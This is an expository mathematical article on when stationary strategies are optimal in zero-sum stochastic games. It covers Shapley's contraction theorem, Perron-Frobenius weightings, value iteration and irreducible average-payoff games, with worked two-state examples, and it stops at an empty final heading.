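# When stationary strategies suffice for Nash equilibrium in repeated zero-sum games

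## Stochastic games, stationary strategies and positive matrices

In a stochastic game, players move among finitely many states in a series of steps. At each step, the current state and the players' actions determine each player's payoff and the probability of moving to each state next. Lloyd Shapley introduced these games in 1953, and *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes his model as the first general dynamic model of a game. A repeated game, where the same players face the same payoffs over and over, is the special case with a single state. A two-player game is zero-sum when one player loses whatever the other wins.

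In a stochastic game, a player could let each move depend on everything that has happened so far. A stationary strategy instead assigns one choice, possibly a random one, to each state, and the player makes that choice whenever the state comes up. Vrieze, in *Stochastic Games and Stationary Strategies*, gives two reasons to want such strategies. The player has to remember only one rule per state, and the strategy's guarantees still hold when the players can see only the current state.

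Shapley proved that a player loses nothing by using a stationary strategy if the players discount future payoffs. Under the long-run average payoff, the loss depends on the game. In the Big Match, the simplest bad case according to *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges* (2026), one player has no stationary strategy that guarantees anything near the value of the game. That value still exists because, as *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) recounts, Mertens and Neyman proved in the early 1980s that every finite zero-sum stochastic game has a value under the average payoff.

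### Matrix games and the minimax theorem

In a matrix game, both players move once, at the same time. Player 1 picks a row i, player 2 picks a column j, and player 2 pays player 1 the entry M(i, j). If the entry is negative, player 1 pays player 2 instead. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't, so M has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

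If player 1 commits to a row, she can guarantee only −1, since player 2 may choose the column that is bad for her. If player 2 commits to a column, he can guarantee only that she wins no more than +1. Randomising closes this gap. Suppose she shows heads with probability q. Her expected payoff is 2q − 1 against heads and 1 − 2q against tails, and the smaller of the two is largest at q = 1/2, where both are 0. By symmetry, player 2 can hold her expected payoff to 0 by tossing a fair coin.

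A mixed action is a probability for each row (write x) or for each column (write y), and M(x, y) is the expected payoff when the players draw independently. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 is the statement that for every finite matrix

max over x of min over y of M(x, y) = min over y of max over x of M(x, y).

The common number is the value, val[M], which is the expected payoff that player 1 can guarantee and player 2 can keep her from exceeding. Mixed actions that do this are optimal. Émile Borel, who had worked on such games before the theorem was proved, suspected that some of them have no value even with randomising, according to *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*.

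For a two-by-two table there is a formula. If no entry is at once the smallest in its row and the largest in its column, both players must mix, and a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d) has

val = (ad − bc) / (a + d − b − c).

This is the smallest interesting case of a 1950 result of Shapley and Snow. *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces* (Vrieze, 1987) states the result for larger tables. For matching pennies it gives 0/4 = 0, which is the correct value.

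Two further properties of val are simple but useful. Raising entries never lowers the value, and adding a constant c to every entry adds c to the value. Together, they imply that if two tables differ by at most d in each entry, their values differ by at most d.

### Why equilibrium and optimal play coincide

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player gains by changing only their own strategy. In a zero-sum game with a value, the equilibria are exactly the pairs of optimal strategies. The proof is short and uses no properties of matrices, so it also covers stochastic games.

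Let σ and τ stand for whole strategies of players 1 and 2, and K(σ, τ) for the payoff to player 1. Suppose the game has value v and that σ\* and τ\* are optimal. Since σ\* guarantees v against everyone, K(σ\*, τ\*) is at least v. Since τ\* holds everyone to v, it is at most v. So it equals v, and then for all σ and τ

K(σ, τ\*) ≤ K(σ\*, τ\*) ≤ K(σ\*, τ).

The left inequality means that player 1 cannot gain by changing strategy, and the right one means the same for player 2. Conversely, if a pair satisfies both inequalities and has payoff k, then σ\* guarantees player 1 at least k and τ\* holds her to at most k. Player 1 cannot guarantee more than a cap that player 2 can enforce, so k is the value and both strategies are optimal.

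It follows that a zero-sum game has the same payoffs at every equilibrium. Nash noted this in 1950 in *Equilibrium points in n person games*, adding that it need not hold in general. Player 1's strategy from one equilibrium and player 2's strategy from another also form an equilibrium.

A strategy is ε-optimal if it guarantees the value up to ε. In some games, a player has an ε-optimal strategy for every ε > 0 but no optimal strategy. Such a game has a value but no exact Nash equilibrium.

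### States, strategies and histories

A zero-sum stochastic game has finitely many states, and each player has finitely many actions in each state. The players choose their actions simultaneously. If player 1 picks i and player 2 picks j in state s, player 2 pays player 1 r(s, i, j), and the next state is s′ with probability p(s′ | s, i, j). Both players see the actions and the new state before choosing again.

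*A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) classifies strategies by the information they use. A history-dependent strategy assigns a mixed action to every history, which consists of the past states and actions and the current state. A Markov strategy uses only the current state and the step number, and a stationary strategy uses only the current state. A stationary strategy is pure if it does not randomise, so it specifies one action per state.

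With two states and two actions for each player in each state, each step has 8 possible combinations of state and actions, so 8⁴ × 2 = 8,192 histories could precede the choice at step 5. A history-dependent strategy needs an instruction for each history, while a stationary strategy needs only two instructions, one for each state.

An optimal strategy's guarantee must hold against every opponent, including those who use the whole history. Showing that a stationary strategy is best when both players are restricted to stationary strategies is a weaker result.

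### Two ways to score an endless game

The discounted payoff puts weight λ(1−λ)^(n−1) on the payoff at step n, with λ between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1, so a player who earns c at every step has a discounted payoff of c. A small λ means patient players. Notation varies. Neyman, in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, writes β for 1 − λ, while Vrieze's 1987 book uses an interest rate α, with 1/(1+α) in place of 1 − λ, and leaves the sum unscaled.

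The average payoff is the long-run mean payoff per step, so the payoffs from any finite stretch of play do not affect it. It is harder to define than the discounted payoff because the mean of the first N payoffs may not converge as N grows. The usual solution is to take the lower limit of the expected means, which is roughly the lowest value they keep coming close to.

Even that wording is ambiguous, as a single-player example from Neyman shows. A fair coin picks one of two states at every step, and in either state one action pays 1 and the other pays 0. The player looks at the state at step 2 and from then on alternates between the two actions in blocks that end at 3!, 4!, 5! and so on. Which action comes first depends on that state. Each block is much longer than all the play before it, so in any single play the running mean keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1, and its lower limit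 is 0. But at every step from the second on, the player receives 1 under exactly one of the two equally likely states at step 2, so the expected mean tends to 1/2.

Stationary strategies make this difficulty vanish. If both players use them, the states form a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the present one. Let P be its matrix of transition probabilities and r the vector of expected payoffs, one per state. The payoffs for each starting state are then

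discounted: λ(I − (1−λ)P)⁻¹ r

average: Q r, where Q is the limit of (I + P + … + P^(N−1))/N.

The limit Q always exists. Its rows give the long-run share of time that play spends in each state, depending on where it began.

### One state: matching pennies for ever

In the simplest case, two players repeat a matrix game M forever. There is only one state, so a stationary strategy plays the same mixed action at every step. Suppose player 1 plays x\*, an optimal mixed action in the one-shot game, at every step.

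Whatever strategy player 2 uses, after any history it prescribes some mixed action y, which he cannot correlate with player 1's current draw. Her expected payoff at that step is therefore M(x\*, y), which is at least val[M]. Since this holds at every step, any weighted average of these expected payoffs is at least val[M], and so is the lower limit of their means. By the same argument, player 2 can hold her to at most val[M] by repeating his one-shot optimum. Repeating the one-shot optimum is therefore optimal for each player under both payoffs, and the pair of repeated optima is a Nash equilibrium.

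In matching pennies, both players toss a fair coin at every step and the value is 0. Tossing the coin guarantees a player an average of 0 per step, but it earns no more than that even against an opponent who always shows heads. A player who noticed the pattern could earn 1 per step.

Stationary play suffices here under both the discounted and the average payoff. With discounting, tossing a fair coin is the only optimal play. If player 1 departs from it after some history that can occur, player 2 can exploit her at that point and toss a fair coin after every other history, which brings her total below 0. With the average payoff, other strategies are also optimal, such as showing heads a million times and then tossing the coin.

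What makes the one-state case so easy is that today's actions have no effect on tomorrow's game. With several states they do.

### Against a stationary opponent, a pure stationary reply is enough

If player 2 commits to a stationary strategy τ, player 1 faces a one-player problem, a Markov decision process. Her payoff for action i in state s is the average of r(s, i, j) over his mixed action in s, and her transition probabilities are averaged the same way. Some pure stationary strategy is then a best reply from every starting state at once, under either the discounted or the average payoff.

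Part of the reason is that memory cannot help her. For a given starting state, she can replace any strategy with one that depends only on the current state and the step number. The new strategy picks action i in state s at step n with the same probability as the original does, conditional on being in s at that step. Vrieze shows by induction on n that the two strategies give each state-action pair the same probability at every step, so the expected payoffs at every step are also the same.

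To get rid of the step number under discounting, Neyman's proof, which goes back to David Blackwell in 1962, looks for numbers w(s) with

w(s) = max over i of [ λ r(s, i) + (1−λ) Σ p(s′ | s, i) w(s′) ],

where r(s, i) and p(s′ | s, i) already average over player 2's mixture. The right-hand side shrinks the distance between any two candidates for w by a factor of at least 1 − λ, so there is exactly one solution. Let player 1 choose in each state an action that attains the maximum. At every step λ times the current payoff plus (1−λ) times the expected next w then equals the current w. For any other strategy it is at most the current w. Adding up over all the steps with the discount weights, the w's cancel in pairs, and what is left is that her rule earns w(s) from state s and no other strategy earns more.

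For the average payoff, the argument uses the fact that there are only finitely many pure stationary strategies. By the formula with (I − (1−λ)P)⁻¹, the discounted payoff of each is a quotient of two polynomials in λ. Two such functions either coincide or cross finitely often, so one strategy must be best for all λ below some threshold. Neyman shows that this strategy also has the highest average payoff. No other strategy's expected total payoff exceeds this one's by more than a constant that doesn't depend on the number of steps.

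We can therefore check a proposed equilibrium in stationary strategies by hand, comparing each player's strategy with a finite list of pure stationary alternatives. Finding the pair is harder, because the best reply to τ depends on τ, and a strategy that is best against one opponent may do very badly against another. The counting argument also fails with two players, because the optimal mixtures change with λ. Renault gives a small game whose discounted value is 1/(1+√λ), which is not a rational function of λ.

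### Irreducible, unichain and absorbing

Under the average payoff, much turns on where play can go and whether it can come back.

A game is irreducible if every pair of stationary strategies leads from each state to every other state with positive probability. A recurrent class of a Markov chain is a set of states that the chain never leaves once inside, and within which it keeps returning to each state. A game is unichain if every pair of stationary strategies produces exactly one recurrent class. Every irreducible game is unichain, but a unichain game may also have transient states, which play eventually leaves for good. A game with two absorbing states, which play never leaves, cannot be unichain.

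These conditions apply to infinitely many pairs of strategies, but only the pure pairs need to be checked. Mixing over actions only adds possible transitions to those of some pure pair. The added transitions cannot cut a route between two states or split a recurrent class in two.

### The Perron-Frobenius theorem

Irreducibility is defined first for matrices and then for games. Let A be a square matrix with no negative entries, and suppose there is an arrow from i to j whenever A(i, j) is positive. A is irreducible if one can follow arrows from any index to any other.

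For such a matrix, the largest absolute value ρ among the eigenvalues is itself a positive eigenvalue, called the Perron eigenvalue. It is a simple root of the characteristic polynomial and has an eigenvector with strictly positive entries. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Perron-Frobenius theorem*, Oskar Perron proved this in 1907 for matrices with only positive entries, and Georg Frobenius extended it in 1912.

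The matrix A with rows (1, 4) and (1, 1) has eigenvalues 3 and −1. The vector (2, 1) belongs to 3, since 2 + 4 = 6 and 2 + 1 = 3. The vector (2, −1) belongs to −1 and must have mixed signs, because a strictly positive eigenvector can only belong to ρ. To prove this, we apply the theorem to the transpose of A, which gives a positive row vector w with wA = ρw. If Ax = μx with x positive, then wAx equals both ρ(wx) and μ(wx), and wx is positive, so μ = ρ.

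Without irreducibility, the conclusion can fail. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) is not irreducible, because it has no arrow from the second index back to the first. Its only eigenvalue is 1, a double root of the characteristic polynomial, and its eigenvectors are the nonzero multiples of (1, 0).

The theorem gives the long-run frequencies of the states of a Markov chain. Each row of the transition matrix P adds up to 1, so the vector of ones is a positive eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, and the Perron eigenvalue is 1. If P is irreducible, applying the theorem to the transpose gives a positive row vector π with πP = π. Scaled to add up to 1, π is the unique invariant distribution, meaning that if the state has distribution π now, it also has distribution π at the next step. If the rows of P are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7), then π = (3/4, 1/4). If the payoff is 4 in the first state and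 0 in the second, the long-run average payoff is 3 from either starting state.

The chain with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) is irreducible with π = (1/2, 1/2), but its eigenvalues, 1 and −1, have equal absolute value. From either starting state, the chain alternates between the two states, so the probability of being in a given state at step n does not converge. The share of time spent in each state still converges to 1/2, which is enough to determine the average payoff.

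A unichain P also has exactly one invariant distribution, which gives the transient states probability zero. When there are two recurrent classes, each has its own invariant distribution, every weighted average of the two is also invariant, and the average payoff can depend on the starting state.

### A two-state game

The following is about the smallest stochastic game in which actions affect the future. In state 1 each player chooses action a or b. In state 2 neither player has a choice.

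| State 1 | Player 2 picks a | Player 2 picks b |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks a | pays 2; go to state 2 | pays 0; go to state 2 with probability 1/2, otherwise stay |
| Player 1 picks b | pays 0; go to state 2 with probability 1/2, otherwise stay | pays 2; go to state 2 |

State 2 pays 0, and from there play returns to state 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise stays put.

A stationary strategy here is a single number, the probability of picking a in state 1. The game is irreducible because each step moves play to the other state with probability at least 1/2, whatever the players do. Player 1 would like to match, but a match sends play to state 2 for certain, where it stays for two steps on average and her payoff is zero. A mismatch gives her no immediate payoff and keeps play in state 1 with probability 1/2. The value of a match to her therefore depends on how much better it is to start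 a step in state 1 than in state 2, which in turn depends on how both players will act in state 1 from then on.

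## Games that can end at any step: Shapley's 1953 theorem

In Shapley's 1953 model, unlike in the two-state game, play can stop. After the players pick i and j in state s, the game moves to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, i, j) or ends. Shapley required these probabilities to add up to less than 1 for every s, i and j, and the shortfall is the probability that play ends there. There are finitely many stopping probabilities, so they have a smallest value λ > 0.

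The objective is the expected total of player 1's payoffs until the game ends. This total is always finite because play reaches step n with probability at most (1−λ)^(n−1). If no single payoff exceeds M in absolute value, the expected total lies between −M/λ and M/λ. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) starts from this bound and follows the original paper's argument step by step.

### Why stopping amounts to discounting

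Suppose first that every stopping probability equals λ. Then play reaches step n with probability (1−λ)^(n−1), whatever the players do. The expected total payoff is the sum of the expected payoffs at each step, weighted by these probabilities, which is the discounted payoff divided by λ. Dividing by a fixed number does not change which strategies are optimal. A player who discounts at 5% per step and a player who faces a 5% chance that each step is the last therefore rank all strategies the same way.

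If the stopping probabilities vary, a small change to the game makes them equal. *Policy iteration for perfect information stochastic mean payoff games* (Akian and Gaubert, 2013) adds a "cemetery" state, which pays 0 and which play never leaves. Suppose λ = 0.1 and some pair of actions ends the original game with probability 0.28. In the new game, that pair ends play with probability 0.1, and if play continues, it moves to the cemetery with probability 0.2. Since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, player 1's expected payoff is the same as before. So results about games with stopping also hold for discounted games, and vice versa.

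### The one-step games

Suppose the players knew what each state would be worth to player 1 from the next step on. If state s′ were worth x(s′), and an ended game were worth 0, then in state s they would be playing an ordinary matrix game with the entries

r(s, i, j) + Σ p(s′ | s, i, j) x(s′).

Let T(x)(s) be the value of this matrix game. The map T, which turns a list of guesses x into a new list T(x), is the Shapley operator. Shapley's theorem has three parts:

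- There is exactly one vector V with T(V) = V.
- V(s) is the value of the stochastic game that starts in state s.
- If a player uses, in each state, an optimal mixed action of the one-step game built on V, the resulting stationary strategy is optimal.

### T brings any two guesses closer together

The proof begins with the fact that the values of two matrix games B and C cannot differ by more than their entries do:

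|val[B] − val[C]| ≤ max |B(i, j) − C(i, j)|.

This step needs the game to be zero-sum. In other games, a tiny change in the payoffs can make an equilibrium payoff jump. Suppose player 1 chooses between two rows and player 2 has only one column. The top row pays ε to player 1 and nothing to player 2, and the bottom row pays nothing to player 1 and 1 to player 2. If ε = 0.001, player 1 picks the top row and player 2 gets 0. If ε = −0.001, she picks the bottom row and he gets 1. A change of 0.002 in one entry therefore changes player 2's equilibrium payoff by 1. This is why Sorin, in *Discounted Stochastic Games*, uses a different fixed-point theorem, Kakutani's, for general-sum games, which Fink treated in 1964.

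Now take two vectors of guesses, x and y, and let D be the largest difference between them in any state. The two one-step games in state s have the same payoffs r(s, i, j), so their entries differ only by Σ p(s′ | s, i, j) (x(s′) − y(s′)). The probabilities add up to at most 1 − λ, so this is at most (1−λ)D in absolute value. By the inequality for matrix games, the values differ by no more than that. Writing ‖x‖ for the largest absolute value among the entries of x, we get

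‖T(x) − T(y)‖ ≤ (1−λ) ‖x − y‖.

A map that shrinks every distance by a fixed factor below 1 is a contraction, and contractions have exactly one fixed point. If we apply T repeatedly, starting from any x, each change is at most 1 − λ times the previous one, so the sum of the changes is finite and the sequence converges to some vector V. Since T is continuous, T(V) = V. If V′ is also a fixed point, the distance between V and V′ is at most 1 − λ times itself, so it is 0 and V′ = V.

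Sorin's other chapter, *The Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, shows that little of this depends on matrices. It assumes only that raising the guesses never lowers the result, and that adding a constant c > 0 to all of them raises the result by at most c. Discounting turns any operator with these two properties into a contraction with factor 1 − λ.

### Why the fixed point is the value

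Applying T n times to x = 0 gives the values of the game cut off after n steps. The steps after the cut-off are worth at most (1−λ)^n M/λ to either player, so these values converge to the value of the full game. They also converge to V, so V is that value.

In the cut-off game, a player's best mixture may depend on how many steps remain, so in general she needs a Markov strategy. The full game has the same continuation every time play reaches a given state, so her best mixture there need not depend on the step number.

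The optimal strategies come from the one-step games built on V. Let player 1 use an optimal mixture of the one-step game in whichever state she is in. Player 2 may use any strategy, including one that remembers everything. After any history that ends in state s, his strategy prescribes some mixture, and against every mixture hers guarantees

E[payoff now + V(next state)] ≥ V(s),

where V counts as 0 once the game has ended. Add up the expectations of these inequalities over the first n steps. The terms for the intermediate states cancel, which leaves

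E[total of the first n payoffs] + E[V(state at step n+1)] ≥ V(starting state).

Play continues after n steps with probability at most (1−λ)^n, so the second term on the left tends to 0 as n grows. Player 1's expected total is therefore at least V(starting state), whatever player 2 does. With the roles reversed, the same argument shows that player 2 can keep player 1's expected total to at most V(starting state). Both stationary strategies are therefore optimal, even against history-dependent strategies, and together they form a Nash equilibrium.

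Because the game is zero-sum, player 1's mixture guarantees her V(s) against every reply. In a general-sum equilibrium, a player can usually count on her payoff only if the others play their equilibrium strategies.

As Kalogiannis recounts, Shapley proved this step by altering the game. In the altered game, play ends after at most t steps, and at the last step player 1 also receives the expected V of the state that would have come next. The stationary strategies are optimal in this game for every t. Its payoffs differ from those of the real game by an amount that shrinks like (1−λ)^t, so the strategies are also optimal in the real game.

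Sorin shows that if a player's mixture in every one-step game is within ε of optimal, then her stationary strategy is within ε/λ of optimal in the whole game. This is because she loses at most ε per step, and the game lasts at most 1/λ steps on average.

### The two-state game with discounting

To apply the theorem to the two-state game, it is convenient to scale the totals back to discounted payoffs. Let v = λV, and let p stand again for transition probabilities that add up to 1. The fixed-point equation becomes

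v(s) = val[ λ r(s, i, j) + (1−λ) Σ p(s′ | s, i, j) v(s′) ].

In state 1, a match pays 2 and sends play to state 2, so it is worth 2λ + (1−λ)v(2). A mismatch pays nothing and leads to either state with probability 1/2, so it is worth (1−λ)(v(1) + v(2))/2. The one-step game has the match entry on its diagonal and the mismatch entry off it. By tossing a fair coin, either player can make the expected payoff equal to the average of the two, which must then be the value. With the equation for state 2, where nobody has a choice, this gives

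v(1) = λ + (1−λ)(v(1) + 3v(2))/4

v(2) = (1−λ)(v(1) + v(2))/2.

The second equation gives v(2) = (1−λ)v(1)/(1+λ). Substituting this into the first, we get

v(1) = 2(1+λ)/(5−λ) and v(2) = 2(1−λ)/(5−λ).

At λ = 1/2, the discounted values are 2/3 from state 1 and 2/9 from state 2. Equivalently, if each step has a 50% chance of being the last, player 1 can expect to win 4/3 in total from state 1 and 4/9 from state 2. As λ goes to 0, both discounted values approach 2/5, so the starting state matters less.

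Because of the symmetry, the fair coin is optimal in state 1 for every λ. Usually the optimal mixture changes with λ. The value 1/(1+√λ), which Renault reports for a small game, is the solution of an equation of this kind. Suppose that if both players pick a, player 1 gets 0 and they play again. If exactly one of them picks a, she gets 1 at this step and at every later one. If both pick b, she gets 0 for ever. The fixed-point equation is then

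v = val of the table with rows ((1−λ)v, 1) and (1, 0) = 1/(2 − (1−λ)v),

and its solution between 0 and 1 is v = 1/(1+√λ). Player 1's optimal probability of picking a is also 1/(1+√λ). It is 2/3 at λ = 1/4 and about 0.91 at λ = 1/100. She is using a stationary strategy in both cases, but a different one.

### Value iteration

The proof also gives a way to compute the value, called value iteration. It starts from any guess and applies the operator repeatedly until the values converge. For the two-state game at λ = 1/2, each round replaces v(1) by 1/2 + (v(1) + 3v(2))/8 and v(2) by (v(1) + v(2))/4.

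| Round | v(1) | v(2) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6667 |
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0 | 0.2222 |
| 2 | 0.5625 | 0.1250 | 0.1042 |
| 3 | 0.6172 | 0.1719 | 0.0503 |
| 4 | 0.6416 | 0.1973 | 0.0251 |
| 5 | 0.6542 | 0.2097 | 0.0125 |
| 6 | 0.6604 | 0.2160 | 0.0063 |

The theorem implies that the error at least halves in each round, and from round 2 on it almost exactly halves. We can also bound the error without knowing the answer, since it is at most (1−λ)/λ times the largest change in the last round. At λ = 1/2, the bound equals that change. In round 6 the largest change was 0.0063, which is close to the actual error.

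The method is slow for patient players. At λ = 0.01, the error is guaranteed to shrink only by a factor of 0.99 per round, so it takes about 460 rounds to be sure of cutting it by a factor of 100. *Computing the smallest fixed point of order-preserving nonexpansive mappings* (2008) recommends policy iteration when the factor is close to 1. Policy iteration fixes a stationary strategy for one player, computes the exact payoffs when the opponent replies optimally, and then switches to a strategy that is optimal in the one-step games built on those payoffs. Akian and Gaubert prove that if the players move one after the other, (m − n)(1 + ⌊log λ / log(1−λ)⌋) rounds are enough whatever the payoffs of the game, where n is the number of states and m is the number of state-action pairs of the player whose strategy changes.

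### Positive vectors instead of a uniform stopping chance

Shapley's proof is a contraction argument and doesn't use the Perron-Frobenius theorem. It doesn't require states to be reachable from one another, so the game may have absorbing states or regions with no route between them.

The proof uses a trivial positive vector, the vector of ones. For any stationary strategies of the two players, let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from state to state without stopping. Each row of P adds up to at most 1 − λ, so multiplying P by the vector of ones gives a vector whose entries are all at most 1 − λ. The contraction argument works equally well with any other positive vector that every P shrinks by a common factor.

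Shapley's condition can be weakened. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* states it as the requirement that play ends with probability 1. This is weaker than what he assumed, because it allows steps that have no chance of ending the game.

Suppose that every pair of stationary strategies ends the game with certainty. It is enough to check the pure pairs, for the same reason as with irreducibility. Each pure pair has an expected duration from each state, meaning the number of steps played, including the current one. Choose the pure pair for which the durations, summed over all starting states, are largest, and let w(s) be its duration from s. Then for every state s and all actions i and j,

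1 + Σ p(s′ | s, i, j) w(s′) ≤ w(s).

If this were false for some s, i and j, then switching to i and j in state s would make play last longer from s and at least as long from every other state, which contradicts the choice of the pair. So w(s) is the longest expected duration the two players could achieve from s by cooperating.

Let W be the largest of the w(s). Since w(s) − 1 is at most (1 − 1/W)w(s), the inequality implies

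Σ p(s′ | s, i, j) w(s′) ≤ (1 − 1/W) w(s).

Let the distance between two guesses x and y be the largest value of |x(s) − y(s)|/w(s). If this distance is D, then x(s′) and y(s′) differ by at most D w(s′). The entries of the two one-step games in state s then differ by at most (1 − 1/W) D w(s), and so do their values. Dividing by w(s) shows that T shrinks the weighted distance by the factor 1 − 1/W. The rest of the proof is unchanged, since the same inequality also makes the probability that play survives n steps go to 0 under history-dependent strategies. If every stopping probability equals λ, then w(s) = 1/λ everywhere, and the factor is Shapley's 1 − λ.

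*Affine Monotonic and Risk-Sensitive Models in Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2016) traces the one-player version of this result to a paper by Veinott, who attributed it to A. J. Hoffman. For two players, *Stochastic Shortest Path Games and Q-Learning* (Yu, 2014) cites a 1999 lemma by Patek and Bertsekas.

The same weights work for all strategies, which matters because T involves all of them at once. Contraction is easier to prove for a single strategy that ends the game. All eigenvalues of its matrix P lie strictly inside the unit circle, and *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) uses this to construct a norm, specific to that strategy, in which the strategy's operator is a contraction.

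### An example in which state 1 cannot end the game

Suppose state 2 of the two-state game now returns play to state 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends the game. State 1 is unchanged, and the game cannot end there. T is no longer a contraction in the ordinary distance, because adding 1 to both guesses raises T(x)(1) by exactly 1.

Play lasts longest if the players always mismatch in state 1. The durations then satisfy

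w(1) = 1 + (w(1) + w(2))/2 and w(2) = 1 + w(1)/2,

so w(1) = 6 and w(2) = 4. With these weights, T shrinks distances by the factor 5/6 per round. Shapley's theorem therefore still holds. The fixed-point equations are V(1) = 1 + V(1)/4 + 3V(2)/4 and V(2) = V(1)/2, which give V(1) = 8/3 and V(2) = 4/3. Tossing a fair coin in state 1 is again optimal.

One can also keep the ordinary distance and look at several rounds together. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) describes this for one player. If play ends within m steps with at least a fixed positive probability from every state, then m rounds together are a contraction. In the example, play ends within two steps with probability at least 1/4, so two rounds multiply the ordinary distance by at most 3/4. This averages about 0.87 per round, slightly worse than 5/6.

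The Perron-Frobenius theorem gives better weights than either method. When the players always mismatch, the matrix P has rows (1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, 0). It is irreducible, its Perron eigenvalue is (1+√5)/4, or about 0.809, and its positive eigenvector is proportional to (1.618, 1). With this eigenvector as the weights, a mismatch in state 1 and the move from state 2 both shrink them by a factor of 0.809. A match in state 1 shrinks them by a factor of 1/1.618, or about 0.618. So T is a contraction with factor 0.809. No other weights give a smaller factor, because no positive vector w satisfies Pw ≤ cw with c below the Perron eigenvalue.

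Akian and Gaubert prove a general result of this kind for games in which the players move one after the other. Let r be the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of the matrices for all pairs of pure stationary strategies. If r < 1, then for any factor between r and 1 there are positive weights with which the operator contracts by that factor. The same weights work when the players move simultaneously, because one can compare the one-step games entry by entry.

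### When the players can prolong the game for ever

If some pair of stationary strategies never ends the game, T may have many fixed points. Suppose there is one state, in which player 1 can either end the game and receive 1 or wait and receive 0. Player 2 has no choices. The equation V = max(1, V) holds for every V ≥ 1, although the game is worth 1. If player 1 instead loses 1 each time she waits, the equation becomes V = max(1, V − 1), and the only solution is V = 1.

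Having several fixed points also causes problems for value iteration. In games where one player tries to reach a target state and the other tries to prevent it, iterating from 0 converges up to the smallest fixed point and iterating from 1 converges down to the largest, so the gap between them may never close. According to *Widest Paths and Global Propagation in Bounded Value Iteration for Stochastic Games* (2020), the only known rule for stopping the upward iteration with a guaranteed precision was too pessimistic to be practical. When the fixed point is unique, iteration can stop once the gap between the upper and lower sequences is small enough, and *Approximation and Error Bounds for Zero-Sum Stopping Games with Probability Criteria* (2026) uses this rule for games with stopping.

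Yu gives conditions under which Shapley's conclusions hold even if some pairs of strategies never end the game. Each player must have a stationary strategy that protects against an infinite loss. Any pair of stationary strategies that might never end the game must also give a total of plus or minus infinity from some starting state, which gives one player a reason to avoid it. The equation T(V) = V then has a unique solution, both players have optimal stationary strategies, and value iteration converges. The example with costly waiting satisfies these conditions, but the one with free waiting does not.

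## Endless games in which every state keeps recurring

When no pair of actions can end the game, the expected total payoff usually grows without limit, so the average payoff g is the natural score. Gillette studied this case in 1957, four years after Shapley's paper, and concluded that both players have optimal stationary strategies if the game is irreducible.

Gillette's conclusion was right, but according to Vrieze's 1987 book, the proof relied on an incorrect extension of a theorem by Hardy and Littlewood about the link between long-run means and discounted sums. Liggett and Lippman pointed out the error in 1969. By then Hoffman and Karp had published *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* (1966), which reached the same result from the theory of one-player games and added an algorithm for finding the strategies.

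### Why the contraction argument breaks down

Without stopping or discounting, the transition probabilities in the Shapley operator T add up to 1. If we add a constant c to every guess in x, every entry of every one-step game rises by c, and so does T(x). Applying T therefore leaves x and x + c exactly as far apart as before. Federgruen (1980), in *Successive Approximation Methods in Undiscounted Stochastic Games*, notes that T never moves two guesses further apart, but this is not enough to guarantee a fixed point.

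Usually there is none. In the two-state game, where a fair coin is optimal in state 1, the operator is

T(x)(1) = 1 + x(1)/4 + 3x(2)/4 and T(x)(2) = (x(1) + x(2))/2.

At a fixed point, the second equation would force x(1) = x(2), and the first would then read x(1) = 1 + x(1).

Setting λ = 0 in the equation for the scaled values doesn't help either. The payoffs are multiplied by λ, so they drop out, and every constant vector solves the remaining equation. Instead, we can keep λ positive, so that Shapley's theorem applies, and then let λ tend to 0.

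### One positive invariant distribution

Suppose the players of an irreducible game use stationary strategies σ and τ, which give a transition matrix P and a payoff vector r. By the Perron-Frobenius theorem, P has a single, strictly positive invariant distribution q. From every starting state, the average payoff is

q·r = Σ q(s) r(s).

The discounted payoffs v of the same two strategies satisfy v = λr + (1−λ)Pv. Multiplying by q from the left and using qP = q gives q·v = λ q·r + (1−λ) q·v, so q·v = q·r. For every λ, the average of the discounted payoffs over starting states, weighted by q, therefore equals the average payoff.

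The distribution q also varies continuously with the strategies. If a chain has two states and leaves the first with probability a and the second with probability b, then

q = ( b/(a+b), a/(a+b) ).

This is continuous as long as a and b are not both 0. Rogers (1969), in *Nonzero-Sum Stochastic Games*, proves the general case. The equation qP = q gives one linear equation per state, and one of these follows from the others. Replacing it with the condition that the entries of q sum to 1 gives a square system with exactly one solution. Each entry of q is therefore a ratio of two polynomials in the players' probabilities, and the denominator is never 0.

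### A small leak that changes everything

Without irreducibility, the average payoff can be discontinuous in the players' strategies. Suppose that state 1 has payoff 1 and that at each stage play moves from it with probability ε to an absorbing state with payoff 0. If ε is positive, play eventually reaches the absorbing state, and the average payoff from state 1 is 0. If ε = 0, play stays in state 1 and the average payoff is 1. So a player whose strategy determines ε can lower their average payoff from 1 to 0 through an arbitrarily small change in strategy. In the formula for q, this is the case b = 0, a = ε, and at ε = 0 the formula becomes 0/0.

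Discounting smooths the jump. The discounted payoff from state 1 is

λ / (λ + ε − λε),

which is continuous in ε for every fixed λ > 0. But its limit as λ goes to 0 depends on what ε does in the meantime. If ε stays fixed, the limit is 0. If ε shrinks like λ², the limit is 1. If ε = cλ for a constant c > 0, the limit is 1/(1+c), which can be any number strictly between 0 and 1.

Discounted-optimal strategies can have leaks of this size. Thuijsman (1992), in *Optimality and equilibria in stochastic games*, computes that one player's optimal probability of choosing the action that can lead to an absorbing state in the Big Match is λ/(1+λ), which is close to λ when λ is small.

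### The vanishing-discount proof

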